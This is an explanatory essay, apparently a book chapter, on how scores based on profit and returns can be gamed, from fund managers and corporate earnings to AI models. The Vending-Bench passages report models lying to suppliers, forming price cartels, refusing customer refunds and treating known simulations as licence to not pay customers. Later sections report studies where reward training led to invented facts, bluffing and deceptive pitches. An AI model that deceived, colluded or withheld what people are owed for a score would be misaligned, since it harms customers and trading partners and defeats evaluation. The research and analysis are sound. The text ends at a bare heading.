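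Foster and Young proved that no payment scheme based only on returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. The result assumes that unskilled managers can find such bets at fair prices and are willing to risk ruin, which won't be true of all of them. Foster and Young also concluded that delayed bonuses and repayment clauses won't prevent gaming unless clients can see the manager's positions and strategy. Inspecting these is a process check, and it would be easy in this example because the contracts would show that the fund had insured others for more than $100 million.

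### A measure that resists some gaming

A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio by adjusting the fund's risk as the year goes on. A manager who has a lucky spring can take less risk in the autumn to protect the ratio, while an unlucky one can take more. William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch analysed such tricks in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) and proposed a measure that doesn't reward them. For monthly returns it is

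Θ = [12 ÷ (1 − ρ)] × ln(A)

where A is the average over all months of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + f)]^(1 − ρ). Here r is the fund's return in a month, f is the return on government bills, and ρ describes how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The result is the safe yearly return above bills that this investor would consider just as good as the fund. Analysts choose ρ so that someone with no special information gets the best expected score by holding the benchmark, which usually requires a value between 2 and 4.

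Each month enters the average separately, so a manager can't gain by reacting to earlier results. Large losses also reduce the score far more than equally large gains raise it. The crash insurer from the earlier example beats bills by 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 49.5% in the other. With ρ at 3, an ordinary month contributes 1.01^(−2), or 0.980, to the average, and the crash contributes 0.505^(−2), or 3.92. The average is 1.0097, and Θ is −5.8% a year. The Sharpe ratio for the same 100 months is about 0.34, which would look respectable.

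The measure still fails when the record contains no crash. If the insurer goes five years without one, its score is +11.9% a year whatever the value of ρ. Goetzmann and colleagues proved that an uninformed manager can't expect to gain by gaming the measure, but clients see only one record, which may be lucky.

The score also depends on the analyst's choice of ρ. If ρ is close to 1, the insurer's score for the 100 months that include the crash rises from −5.8% to +3.6%. The analyst must therefore decide how much an investor should earn for bearing a crash, which is what the two analysts in the earlier example disagreed about. The measure also requires the fund to report its returns honestly, which it may not do if it estimates the prices of assets that rarely trade.

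### Profit taken from later years

Company managers can often raise this year's profit by cutting or delaying spending. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and asked what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value. Only about 8% would change their accounting assumptions.

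Most of these executives would therefore raise profit by changing what the company does. An auditor could not object, because a company that skips $1 million of maintenance does have $1 million more that quarter. If the neglected machine breaks down a year later and costs $1.5 million, the company has in effect borrowed at 50%. The earlier profit didn't come from better management.

In answer to another question, 78% of the executives said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother, most of them only a small amount. These answers are hypothetical, and they may understate how far the executives would go. The executives explained that investors expect a company to find a few extra cents when it needs them, so missing a target by one cent can look like a sign of serious trouble. An executive who cuts research to hit the target may be protecting shareholders from a fall in the share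 price, although investors created that risk by judging the company against the target.

An early deadline can distort a profit score even when no model is trying to game it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most real profit. Early results covered 15 of the businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and had all lost money. The smallest loss was $18, at a business that had sold nothing, while one offering a Christmas service had made four sales and lost $177. A model that never opened a business would have ranked first at that stage, because ranking by profit so early favours whichever model spent the least.

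### Bing's profitable fault

A company can also gain revenue by serving its customers worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes an experiment in which a fault made Bing show some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were so bad.

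Chance is unlikely to explain either change, because Microsoft had assigned users at random and both were statistically significant. The revenue was real, because advertisers paid for the clicks. If Microsoft had automatically adopted every change that raised revenue per user, it would have kept the fault.

The team dealt with the problem by splitting the number of searches into parts:

searches per user = searches per visit × visits per user

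A good search engine answers questions quickly, so users need fewer searches per visit, and it gives them a reason to come back, so they visit more often. Suppose a typical user makes ten visits a month with two searches each, or 20 searches. With the fault, the user might make nine visits with two and a half searches each, or 22.5. The total is 12.5% higher, but the fall in visits shows that something is wrong. Kohavi and colleagues recommended judging changes mainly by visits per user, and not by revenue per user alone.

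Visits per user is a better measure than revenue, but it is harder to use because most changes barely affect it. Kohavi and colleagues also found that running an experiment longer hardly narrowed the measure's margin of error, because the differences between frequent and occasional users grow as visits add up. Revenue responds within days, which is part of why companies are tempted to rely on it.

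### A year with a vending machine

A business can also profit at the expense of people whose losses don't appear in its accounts. AI models have repeatedly done this in the simulation described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

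Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The public leaderboard shows each model's average over five runs.

The instructions make the year-end bank balance the only measure of the model's performance. Unsold stock doesn't count, although it does in Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler. Customer goodwill doesn't count either, so a model that refunds someone on the last day loses money and gets nothing in return.

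In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. On 24 July 2026 Andon Labs reported a contest between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Japanese technology site TechFeed gives their final balances as about $7,000, $7,400 and $3,200, so Opus 5 came second. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, a figure that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly attributes to the contest. That average was the highest on the leaderboard at the time, but it was only $245 above Claude Opus 4.7's, and both models' results varied by more than $1,000.

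Opus 5 invented rival offers when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six games, compared with Sol's $655. It once identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar deals.

Sol also broke a pricing agreement. According to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to agree to a minimum price of $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent difference could win Sol most of the sales. If the three machines split sales of 90 bottles a day equally, each would make $19.50 a day at the agreed price. By undercutting, Sol could make up to $57.60 a day until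 the others responded.

The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm, because customers usually benefit when a seller breaks an agreement to fix prices. The agreement itself harms them, and Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Refusing refunds also gained Opus 5 very little. If it had refunded as much as Sol did, its balance would have been about $108 (1.5%) lower per game. That money counted toward its balance in the simulation, but it came directly from customers and has nothing to do with running a shop well.

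### Did misconduct pay?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best score so far, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Andon Labs cites it and the older GPT-5.5 as examples of models that did well without misconduct. The table shows each model's average balance over five or six runs in which it ran a machine alone, but some of the conduct occurred in the competitive games.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
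|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in every competitive game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Earlier results also show no clear link between misconduct and profit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five competitive games, but it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

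Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But it also sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. Those mistakes alone could explain the low balance, so the result doesn't show that honesty reduces profit.

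Ordinary skill probably matters more than cheating because the models still have so much room to improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. A model that finds better suppliers and keeps its machine full can easily earn more than a less skilled model that cheats. As models approach the limit of what honest trading can earn, cheating may account for more of the difference between them.

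Comparing different models also can't show whether lying helps a particular one. Some lies clearly helped. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the new supplier matched that price. To measure the total effect of lying, Andon Labs could run the same model many times with and without an instruction to be honest.

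Andon Labs accepts that asking for a low price is normal but treats an invented price history as a lie. Some people would call it good negotiating, and the balance is the same either way. Whether Opus 5.5 showed the intended skill depends on whether its employer wanted a buyer who bluffs.

The models may also behave differently when real people could get hurt. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often knew they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify not paying its customers. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. That may be true across many kinds of task, even if the rate is high in a contest scored only on money.

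A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower its score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude guesses it is an exam and comes 12th") describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it, including that each product has a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's closure and customers' complaints had been staged to test it. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly. It did poorly despite remembering the paper, and a model that treated the simulation as real might have earned more with the same business ability.

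### Counting the hidden costs

A defender of profit could argue that cheating pays in these cases only because the accounts leave out fines, refunds and the cost of a damaged reputation. If they were included, cheating would lower profit and the score would again reflect skill. Real businesses face lawsuits and lose customers, but in the July contest every complaint to the management got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody acted. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 decided in one run to ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. Andon Labs thought that Opus 4.8 avoided misconduct mainly because of the possible consequences. Both observations suggest that penalties would change how some models behave.

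The repair works well when the cost is visible and has a price. Andon Labs could subtract every unpaid refund from a model's final balance. A client who could see the mimic's contracts could subtract the $11.1 million a year it would cost to buy the same insurance from someone else, which would reduce the mimic's profit to zero. A company could set money aside each quarter for postponed maintenance, although someone would have to estimate the amount.

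Lies are harder to deter with fines, because most of them go undetected. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed how deterrence depends on the size of a punishment and the chance of getting caught. To deter someone who cares only about average profit, the fine must be at least the gain divided by that chance. Suppose a false quote saves 35 cents a can on 10,000 cans, or $3,500, and suppliers discover one such lie in 20. The fine would have to be $70,000, but the best model in the table had only $15,515 at the end of the year. A business can't pay more than it owns, so raising the fine beyond that adds no deterrence, much as Foster and Young's mimic can ignore losses beyond the money in the fund. The authorities could demand a deposit, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

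Fines could be smaller if lies were more likely to be detected, but then someone would have to look for them. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids punishing honest mistakes, but it requires a judgement about how the model reached its decision, which scoring by bank balance was meant to make unnecessary.

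Reputation helps only if the people who were cheated find out and can recognise the cheat later. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's false quote may never learn it was false. In the July contest, the models knew their rivals were AI systems, but human names concealed which model ran which machine, so they could not recognise a rival from an earlier game. A fund manager whose fund collapses can sometimes start another, and a chief executive may have left by the time the neglected machines break down.

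Penalties may also lead a model towards the misconduct that is hardest to detect. Fable 5 lied and joined cartels, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an offence rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If the speculation is right, a balance with fines deducted would understate the misconduct, and a developer who used that balance as the reward when training a model to sell would also reward undetected lies.

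## Training AI models on returns, sales and deal profit

Researchers have trained models by rewarding them for the returns on shares they picked, the profit they made by haggling, or writing sales pitches that customers preferred. One model trained to haggle learned to get much better prices than larger general-purpose models could. After training on returns, another model picked US shares that earned less than its earlier picks. Much of the difference arises because share returns depend more on luck than haggling profits do.

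### How many trades a learner needs

Suppose a model can choose between two kinds of share, and one kind returns 0.1 percentage points more over ten trading days, on average. That edge is worth about 2.5% a year, which would please most fund managers. But shares move a lot in ten days, say with a standard deviation of 5%. For an 80% chance of telling the two choices apart, the number of independent observations needed of each is

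n = 2.8² × 2 × 5² ÷ 0.1² = 39,200

This is the A/B test formula with the variance of returns in place of the variance of purchases. A year contains about 25 non-overlapping ten-day periods, so comparing one pair of shares would take nearly 1,600 years. Comparing many pairs at once is faster, but if the gaps for different pairs have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of pairs would provide at most about ten independent results per period, and the comparison would still take about 157 years.

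Training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely without testing whether the difference in scores is statistically significant. Some of the resulting mistakes cancel out over many updates, but the program still has to find the same small edge in the same noise. In a single comparison, the better choice earns more only 50.6% of the time, which gives a J of about 0.011. J is Gupta and Joshi's measure of the gap between the average rewards for good and bad attempts. Training still worked in the maths experiment with 40% of its rewards flipped, but J there was 0.2. Because the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/J², the share picker needs about 300 times as many, and a developer can't produce more years of market history the way they can write more maths problems.

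### Ratings in place of profit

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, reduced the noise by rewarding a model for its ratings of shares instead of its profit. They calculated the correct rating for each share and day in three steps:

1. Take the change in a smoothed price over 3, 7 and 15 days, and divide each change by its recent volatility.
2. Combine the three results, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.
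3. Rank all the days for that share. The top 15% are "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell".

The model earned 1 point for the correct rating and 0.75 for the right direction at the wrong strength. It lost between 0.75 and 2.25 points for other errors. Because the reward is bounded, one lucky jump in a share price can't dominate training.

However, this reward favours optimism. With the penalties as printed, a model with no information about any company would do best by always answering "buy", averaging about −0.06, compared with −0.92 for always answering "sell". Xiao and colleagues wanted some optimism, because they were training on 12 very large US companies and two index funds. They also wanted to penalise wrongly optimistic ratings more than wrongly pessimistic ones, but the printed table does the opposite, perhaps because its row and column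 labels are swapped.

The printed procedure contains a potentially more serious error. The text describes the ratings as based on later returns, but the algorithm calculates them from price changes up to the current day. If the training program did the same, the model could get a perfect score by recognising a trend already in its input.

The model also earned points for dividing its report into five to seven sections and giving a quotation and a source for each claim. This is a limited process check, because the formula detects the formatting of a quotation and a source but doesn't test whether they support the claim. In a sample report on Microsoft, the model wrote that the share's 50-day average price had risen above its 200-day average, which many traders consider a good sign. But it cited a 50-day average of $388.54 and a 200-day average of $411.72, which show the opposite.

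Xiao and colleagues trained an earlier version of their model, Trading-R0, by rewarding format and market results at the same time. Training was unstable, and some of the model's reports had perfect headings and bullet points but nonsensical analysis. The researchers then taught structure, evidence and decisions in separate stages, each beginning with written examples to imitate.

In a test on five companies and an S&P 500 fund from June to August 2024, the final model's returns averaged 5.0%, compared with 3.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A version trained only on examples averaged 1.8% and one trained only on rewards averaged 1.5%, so the market reward did little on its own.

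Those three months fall inside the training data, which run from January 2024 to May 2025. Xiao and colleagues removed the test months from training, but the model still learned from the nine months that followed, including how the same companies had fared, which is look-ahead leakage. The test was also short, so the best Sharpe ratio, 2.72 for Nvidia, has a standard error of about 2. The results don't include the return from simply holding the shares. Xiao and colleagues recommend the model for research support and advise against using it where the stakes are high.

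### Adding a process check to returns

Sun and colleagues rewarded returns directly in their similarly named method, Trade-R1. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a summary of the day's Chinese financial news and market data. It adopts one of 15 investing styles, such as looking for reliable dividends, and picks a portfolio. The market reward, r, is the portfolio's return over the next ten trading days, minus the return on the CSI 300 index and 0.3% for trading costs.

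Sun and colleagues expected a model trained on r alone to memorise which shares had risen and invent reasons for buying them, so they added a check on its reasoning. A search program finds the passages about the chosen shares, and a second language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supports the reasoning, how well the decision follows from the reasoning, and how well the decision fits the evidence. The average of the three scores is the reasoning score, s.

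They tried two ways of combining r and s. The fixed version adds them:

reward = r + 2s

The dynamic version multiplies them, using a different formula for losses:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is above zero
reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or below

With the dynamic version, a gain of 4% earns a reward of 6 if the reasoning is perfect and 2 if it is worthless. A loss of 4% earns −4 with perfect reasoning and −8 with worthless reasoning. Better reasoning therefore raises the reward for both gains and losses. If the reward were r times s, worse reasoning would reduce the penalty for a loss. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with that reward, its reasoning scores averaged 0.711 on profitable decisions and 0.578 on losing ones. With the dynamic version, the average on losing decisions was 0.966.

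Sun and colleagues argue that the dynamic reward also reduces noise, because a lucky trade usually has poor reasoning behind it. But a trader can buy a share for sensible reasons and profit from an unrelated takeover bid. If the reasoning gets a perfect score, the formula multiplies that lucky gain by 1.5. The check lowers the reward for invented reasons, but it doesn't separate good decisions from lucky ones when both come with good arguments.

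The model trained on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025. About 240 trading days and 15 styles make roughly 3,600 different tasks, but only about 24 ten-day periods that don't overlap. Sun and colleagues tested the model on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. The table shows averages over five runs, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

| | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
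|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |
| Untrained model | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Fixed version | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic version | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 |

On Chinese shares, training on returns alone raised the return by five percentage points but halved the reasoning score. The rate of invented facts rose from about 2% to 23%. Adding the process check prevented this without reducing the return, which is the strongest result in the study. But the model's score of 0.97 is on the measure that training rewarded, so it may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. On US shares, its reasoning score was almost the same as the untrained model's.

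The untrained model also earned more on US shares than any of the trained ones. Sun and colleagues prefer the dynamic version because it did better there than the other two trained versions. But it beat the version trained on returns alone by only 2.7 percentage points (standard error about 2) and trailed the untrained model by 1.6 points (standard error about 2.6), and either gap could easily be chance. The evidence that training did harm is stronger for the other two versions. The version trained on returns alone trailed the untrained model by 4.3 points and the fixed version trailed it by 5.5, both slightly more than two standard errors.

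These standard errors cover only the randomness in training and in the models' answers. All the runs traded the same four months, so repeating them can't show what would have happened in a different market. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from four months of returns has a standard error of about 1.7, far larger than any difference between the versions.

The Chinese index had a Sharpe ratio of 3.31, higher than that of every model tested on Chinese shares. The trained models' returns varied about twice as much as the index's, so an investor who borrowed to hold twice as much of the index would have earned about as much as the models did. The reward subtracted the index's return but didn't adjust for risk, so a model could increase it in a rising market by choosing shares that move more than the index.

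### Haggling with simulated buyers

A profit reward worked much better in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model being trained sells one product and bargains in separate conversations with three buyers, each played by another language model with a secret budget. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it has to find out who can pay the most before it runs out of messages.

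The seller knows the product's list price, L, and its own cost, C. If it sells at price P, the reward is

reward = (P − C) ÷ (L − C), up to a maximum of 1

The seller gets a reward of 0 if it makes no deal and −1 if it offers to sell below cost or breaks the format rules. One product, a stroller caddy, had a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, a difference of $16.24. Before training, the model bargained with only one buyer and sold the caddy for $19.00, for a reward of 0.015. After training, it contacted all three buyers and sold the caddy for $32.50, for a reward of 0.847.

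Liu and colleagues trained the model on 802 products in 72 updates, and it learned in three phases:

- In the first 12 updates, it learned not to sell at a loss. The share of attempts that ended in an offer below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5%.
- Up to update 30, it learned to close deals. Its deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but it contacted fewer buyers and sold at prices barely above cost.
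- After that, it learned to hold out for a high price and find the richest buyer. The share of the available surplus it captured in completed deals rose from about 0.07 at update 27 to 0.68, and the proportion of its deals made with the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%.

On 128 new products, the trained seller averaged a reward of 0.58. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, now an old model, did best among the general models tested, with 0.12. It contacted almost every buyer but sold to the richest one in only 38% of its deals.

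Luck affects the reward much less than it affects a stock return. Each buyer's budget is fixed before the conversation begins, and a program rejects any offer above it, so a buyer can't push up the price by overspending by mistake. No outside event changes the product's value during the conversation. Each negotiation produces a result within a few messages, and researchers can run as many new ones as they can afford. If the captured share has a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 140 attempts with each of two ways of bargaining to tell them apart when their averages differ by 0.1, compared with 39,200 for the two kinds of stock.

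The skill also carried over to a different test, with five buyers, less predictable budgets and no limits on the buyers' opening offers. The trained seller scored 0.54, but GPT-5.1 rose to 0.40, partly because the highest opening offer now came from the richest buyer 64% of the time. The trained seller made a deal in 71% of these negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1, so it must have lost many sales that would have benefited both sides. It still earned more because it captured 77% of the surplus when it sold. Much of its profit was money that a softer seller would have left with the buyer, and the reward doesn't distinguish this from finding a buyer who values the product more.

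The reward doesn't distinguish honest bargaining from bluffing either. In the stroller caddy negotiation, the trained seller's instructions allowed any price down to $18.75. It told one buyer that it could not accept less than the list price, then sold to that buyer three turns later for $32.50. It told another buyer, "I cannot go below $34.99." Liu and colleagues describe such tactics as price anchoring, and many people would expect them from a human seller. But the program that calculates the reward compares the price with the cost and doesn't check whether the seller told the truth. The simulated buyers also can't complain afterwards or avoid the seller next time.

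### Pitches that customers prefer

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied whether rewarding sales leads models to mislead customers. A model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred. El and Zou report in the abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the experiment involved no actual purchases or prices.

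El and Zou trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model's pitches with those of its untrained version, and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation. Both headline figures come from Llama, but from different training methods.

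| Llama's training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.28% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The "6.3%" is how far the win rate exceeded 50% after rejection fine-tuning. That method raised misrepresentation by only a relative 5.7%. The 14.0% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, came from text feedback, which had a slightly lower win rate.

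The absolute change is also small. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so the rise of 0.32 percentage points amounts to about three extra misleading pitches. If the pitches were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points. El and Zou ran the check three times and got similar results, but this mainly shows that GPT-4o judges consistently. It doesn't show that the same rise would appear with other products.

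Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate was only 50.1%. Training seems to have made Qwen's pitches slightly less accurate without making them more persuasive, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between sales and honesty.

El and Zou's broader evidence is stronger. They also trained the models to win simulated votes and social media engagement, and measured disinformation, populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across all three settings, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were for Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell with both methods. The comparisons share models and training data, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

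Real people also preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), a result very unlikely to be due to chance. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test still didn't measure purchases.

One pitch by a model trained with text feedback shows how such a reward can encourage models to make up product details. It advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer who sees only the two pitches can't know that the detail was made up, and may prefer the more detailed pitch. In a real shop, some buyers would notice and return the case, but the experiment ended when the customer chose a pitch.

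### Lies that a model knows are lies

A false product detail may be an honest mistake, and improving a model's honesty requires knowing which false statements are mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a test that tries to do this. Each model plays a customer-service agent in areas such as refunds, rent deposits and insurance claims. Before the conversation, the researchers ask it a neutral question about what the customer is owed. They then give it a business reason to deny the claim, such as pressure to keep refunds down, without telling it to lie. They score it for deception only if it answered the neutral question correctly.

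The 18 models varied widely in how often they made false claims. GPT-5.5 made none in the scored cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. The average rate was about 25%, and it rose to about 69% when the researchers told the models to deceive. Some models lied mostly when told to. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, lied in 9% to 16% of cases when it had only a business incentive, but in more than 85% when instructed to.

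The researchers also used the test to train models. Training for honesty reduced deception significantly. None of the rewards that favoured the company produced a statistically significant increase in deception. Training that graded models on deception also didn't make them lie more often under a business incentive, but it did make their lies more successful in a control condition without that incentive.

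The null result is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict El and Zou's findings. KnownLieBench has 64 cases in which the customer is owed something. If each case is run once before training and once after, and the starting rate is about 25%, the rate would have to change by about 21 percentage points to give an 80% chance of detecting the change. El and Zou reported changes in misrepresentation of about half a point or less. The KnownLieBench training experiments were also small and used only a few models. They are evidence that modest training on business rewards doesn't turn most honest answers into lies, but they can't rule out a smaller effect.

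Whether lying saves money also depends on how much the customer trusts the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded against simulated customers who began with low trust, and 58% against those who began with high trust. The models lied about equally often to both. Training a model on the money it saves would therefore reward lies to trusting customers most, although these customers were programmed to check less when they trusted the agent more.

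### Forecasts instead of bets

A developer who wants a model to learn about uncertain events can reward its forecasts instead of its trading profit. The usual reward is based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Like the log score, this score is proper, so a model gets the best average result by reporting its actual probability estimate.

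Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. A model buys one contract whenever its forecast is above the price. Forecasts of 51%, 60% and 99% all lead to the same purchase and the same profit. If the model is trained on profit and writes eight forecasts that are all above 50%, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages 0.248 for the forecast of 51%, 0.240 for 60% and 0.392 for 99%. It also rewards accuracy when the market price is already right and there is no profit to make.

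Luck affects the Brier score. If the true chance of each event is 60%, a developer needs about 750 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting that forecasts of 60% are better than forecasts of 50%. But questions are easier to collect than years of returns, because news reports describe thousands of events with clear outcomes.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel, Danny Franklin, Kris Skotheim, Luke Hewitt and Philipp Schoenegger trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events, using the Brier score as its reward. They used about 110,000 questions, some from the betting site Polymarket and most of them synthetic. When they averaged seven of the model's forecasts for each test question, its Brier score was 0.193, statistically indistinguishable from that of OpenAI's much larger o1. The model was better calibrated than o1,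 meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often events actually happened. The researchers used profit only as a test. With a simple betting rule, the model's forecasts would have made $127, compared with $92 for o1.

Turtel and colleagues also had to stop dividing each reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the usual training method does. That division can stop a proper score from favouring honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and a model writes two forecasts, 10% and 0%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and 0% scores better by 0.01. The other time, 10% scores better by 0.19, so it is the better forecast on average. But dividing by the standard deviation turns every result into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the other, whatever the gap between them. The 0% forecast then gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, and the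 model learns to be overconfident.

The same division is dangerous when the reward is money. If a training program compared a fund that sells fairly priced crash insurance with one that held the benchmark, the fund selling insurance might get +1 in 99 months out of 100 and −1 in the month of the crash. Training would strongly favour selling crash insurance, even though it earns nothing extra on average. Trade-R1's training includes this division, so it could favour shares that usually do slightly better than the index but occasionally collapse.

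Later work extended the forecasting approach. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel and colleagues report that training on the outcomes of real events improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27%, enough to beat a Qwen model seven times its size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and colleagues published at the end of 2025, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions without fixed answer choices. Its reward combined the Brier score with accuracy because the model had to name the right answer and judge its own confidence.

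### When a monetary reward teaches

These experiments differ in their rewards as well as in the amount of luck. The table compares the rewards and how a model could raise each one without the skill its developer wanted.

| Task | Reward | Main source of luck | A way to score without the intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking shares | Ten-day excess return | Unrelated news and market moves | Take more risk in a rising market |
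| Haggling | Share of the surplus | Which buyers appear and how they respond | Bluff about the lowest acceptable price |
| Writing pitches | Customers' preference | Differences in customers' tastes | Invent product details |
| Forecasting | Brier score | Whether an uncertain event happens | Recall an outcome already in the training data |

Trying the same situation many times helps a model learn. Liu and colleagues could run another negotiation over the same stroller caddy, but each day in the market happens only once. Trade-R1 compares eight portfolios on the same day, which removes the effect of movements that affect all eight equally, but not the luck of picking a company that receives a takeover bid.

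The result should also come soon after the decisions that caused it. The haggling seller sends at most seven messages before it gets its reward. A Vending-Bench run takes thousands of messages and ends with one bank balance. A training program that used only that balance would reward every decision in a profitable year, including the bad ones.

Real sales can satisfy both conditions better than share trading, even when individual results are very noisy. Suppose a hotel chain trains a model to set room prices. Profit per website visitor has a standard deviation of $40, because most visitors book nothing, and a better pricing rule would add $1 on average. By the same formula, the chain needs about 25,000 visitors for each rule, not far below the 39,200 observations needed for shares. But if it has 10,000 visitors a day and randomly divides them between the two rules, it will have enough in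 about five days.

Training the model on the hotel chain's profit per visitor can still teach it the wrong thing. The model might raise that profit by adding a cleaning fee on the last page, after customers have entered their card details. Fewer of those customers may come back, but most people don't book another hotel for months. By the time the chain could tell whether the fee had raised profit in the long run, it could have trained the model on more than a million other visits.

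## Why expert judgement stays contested

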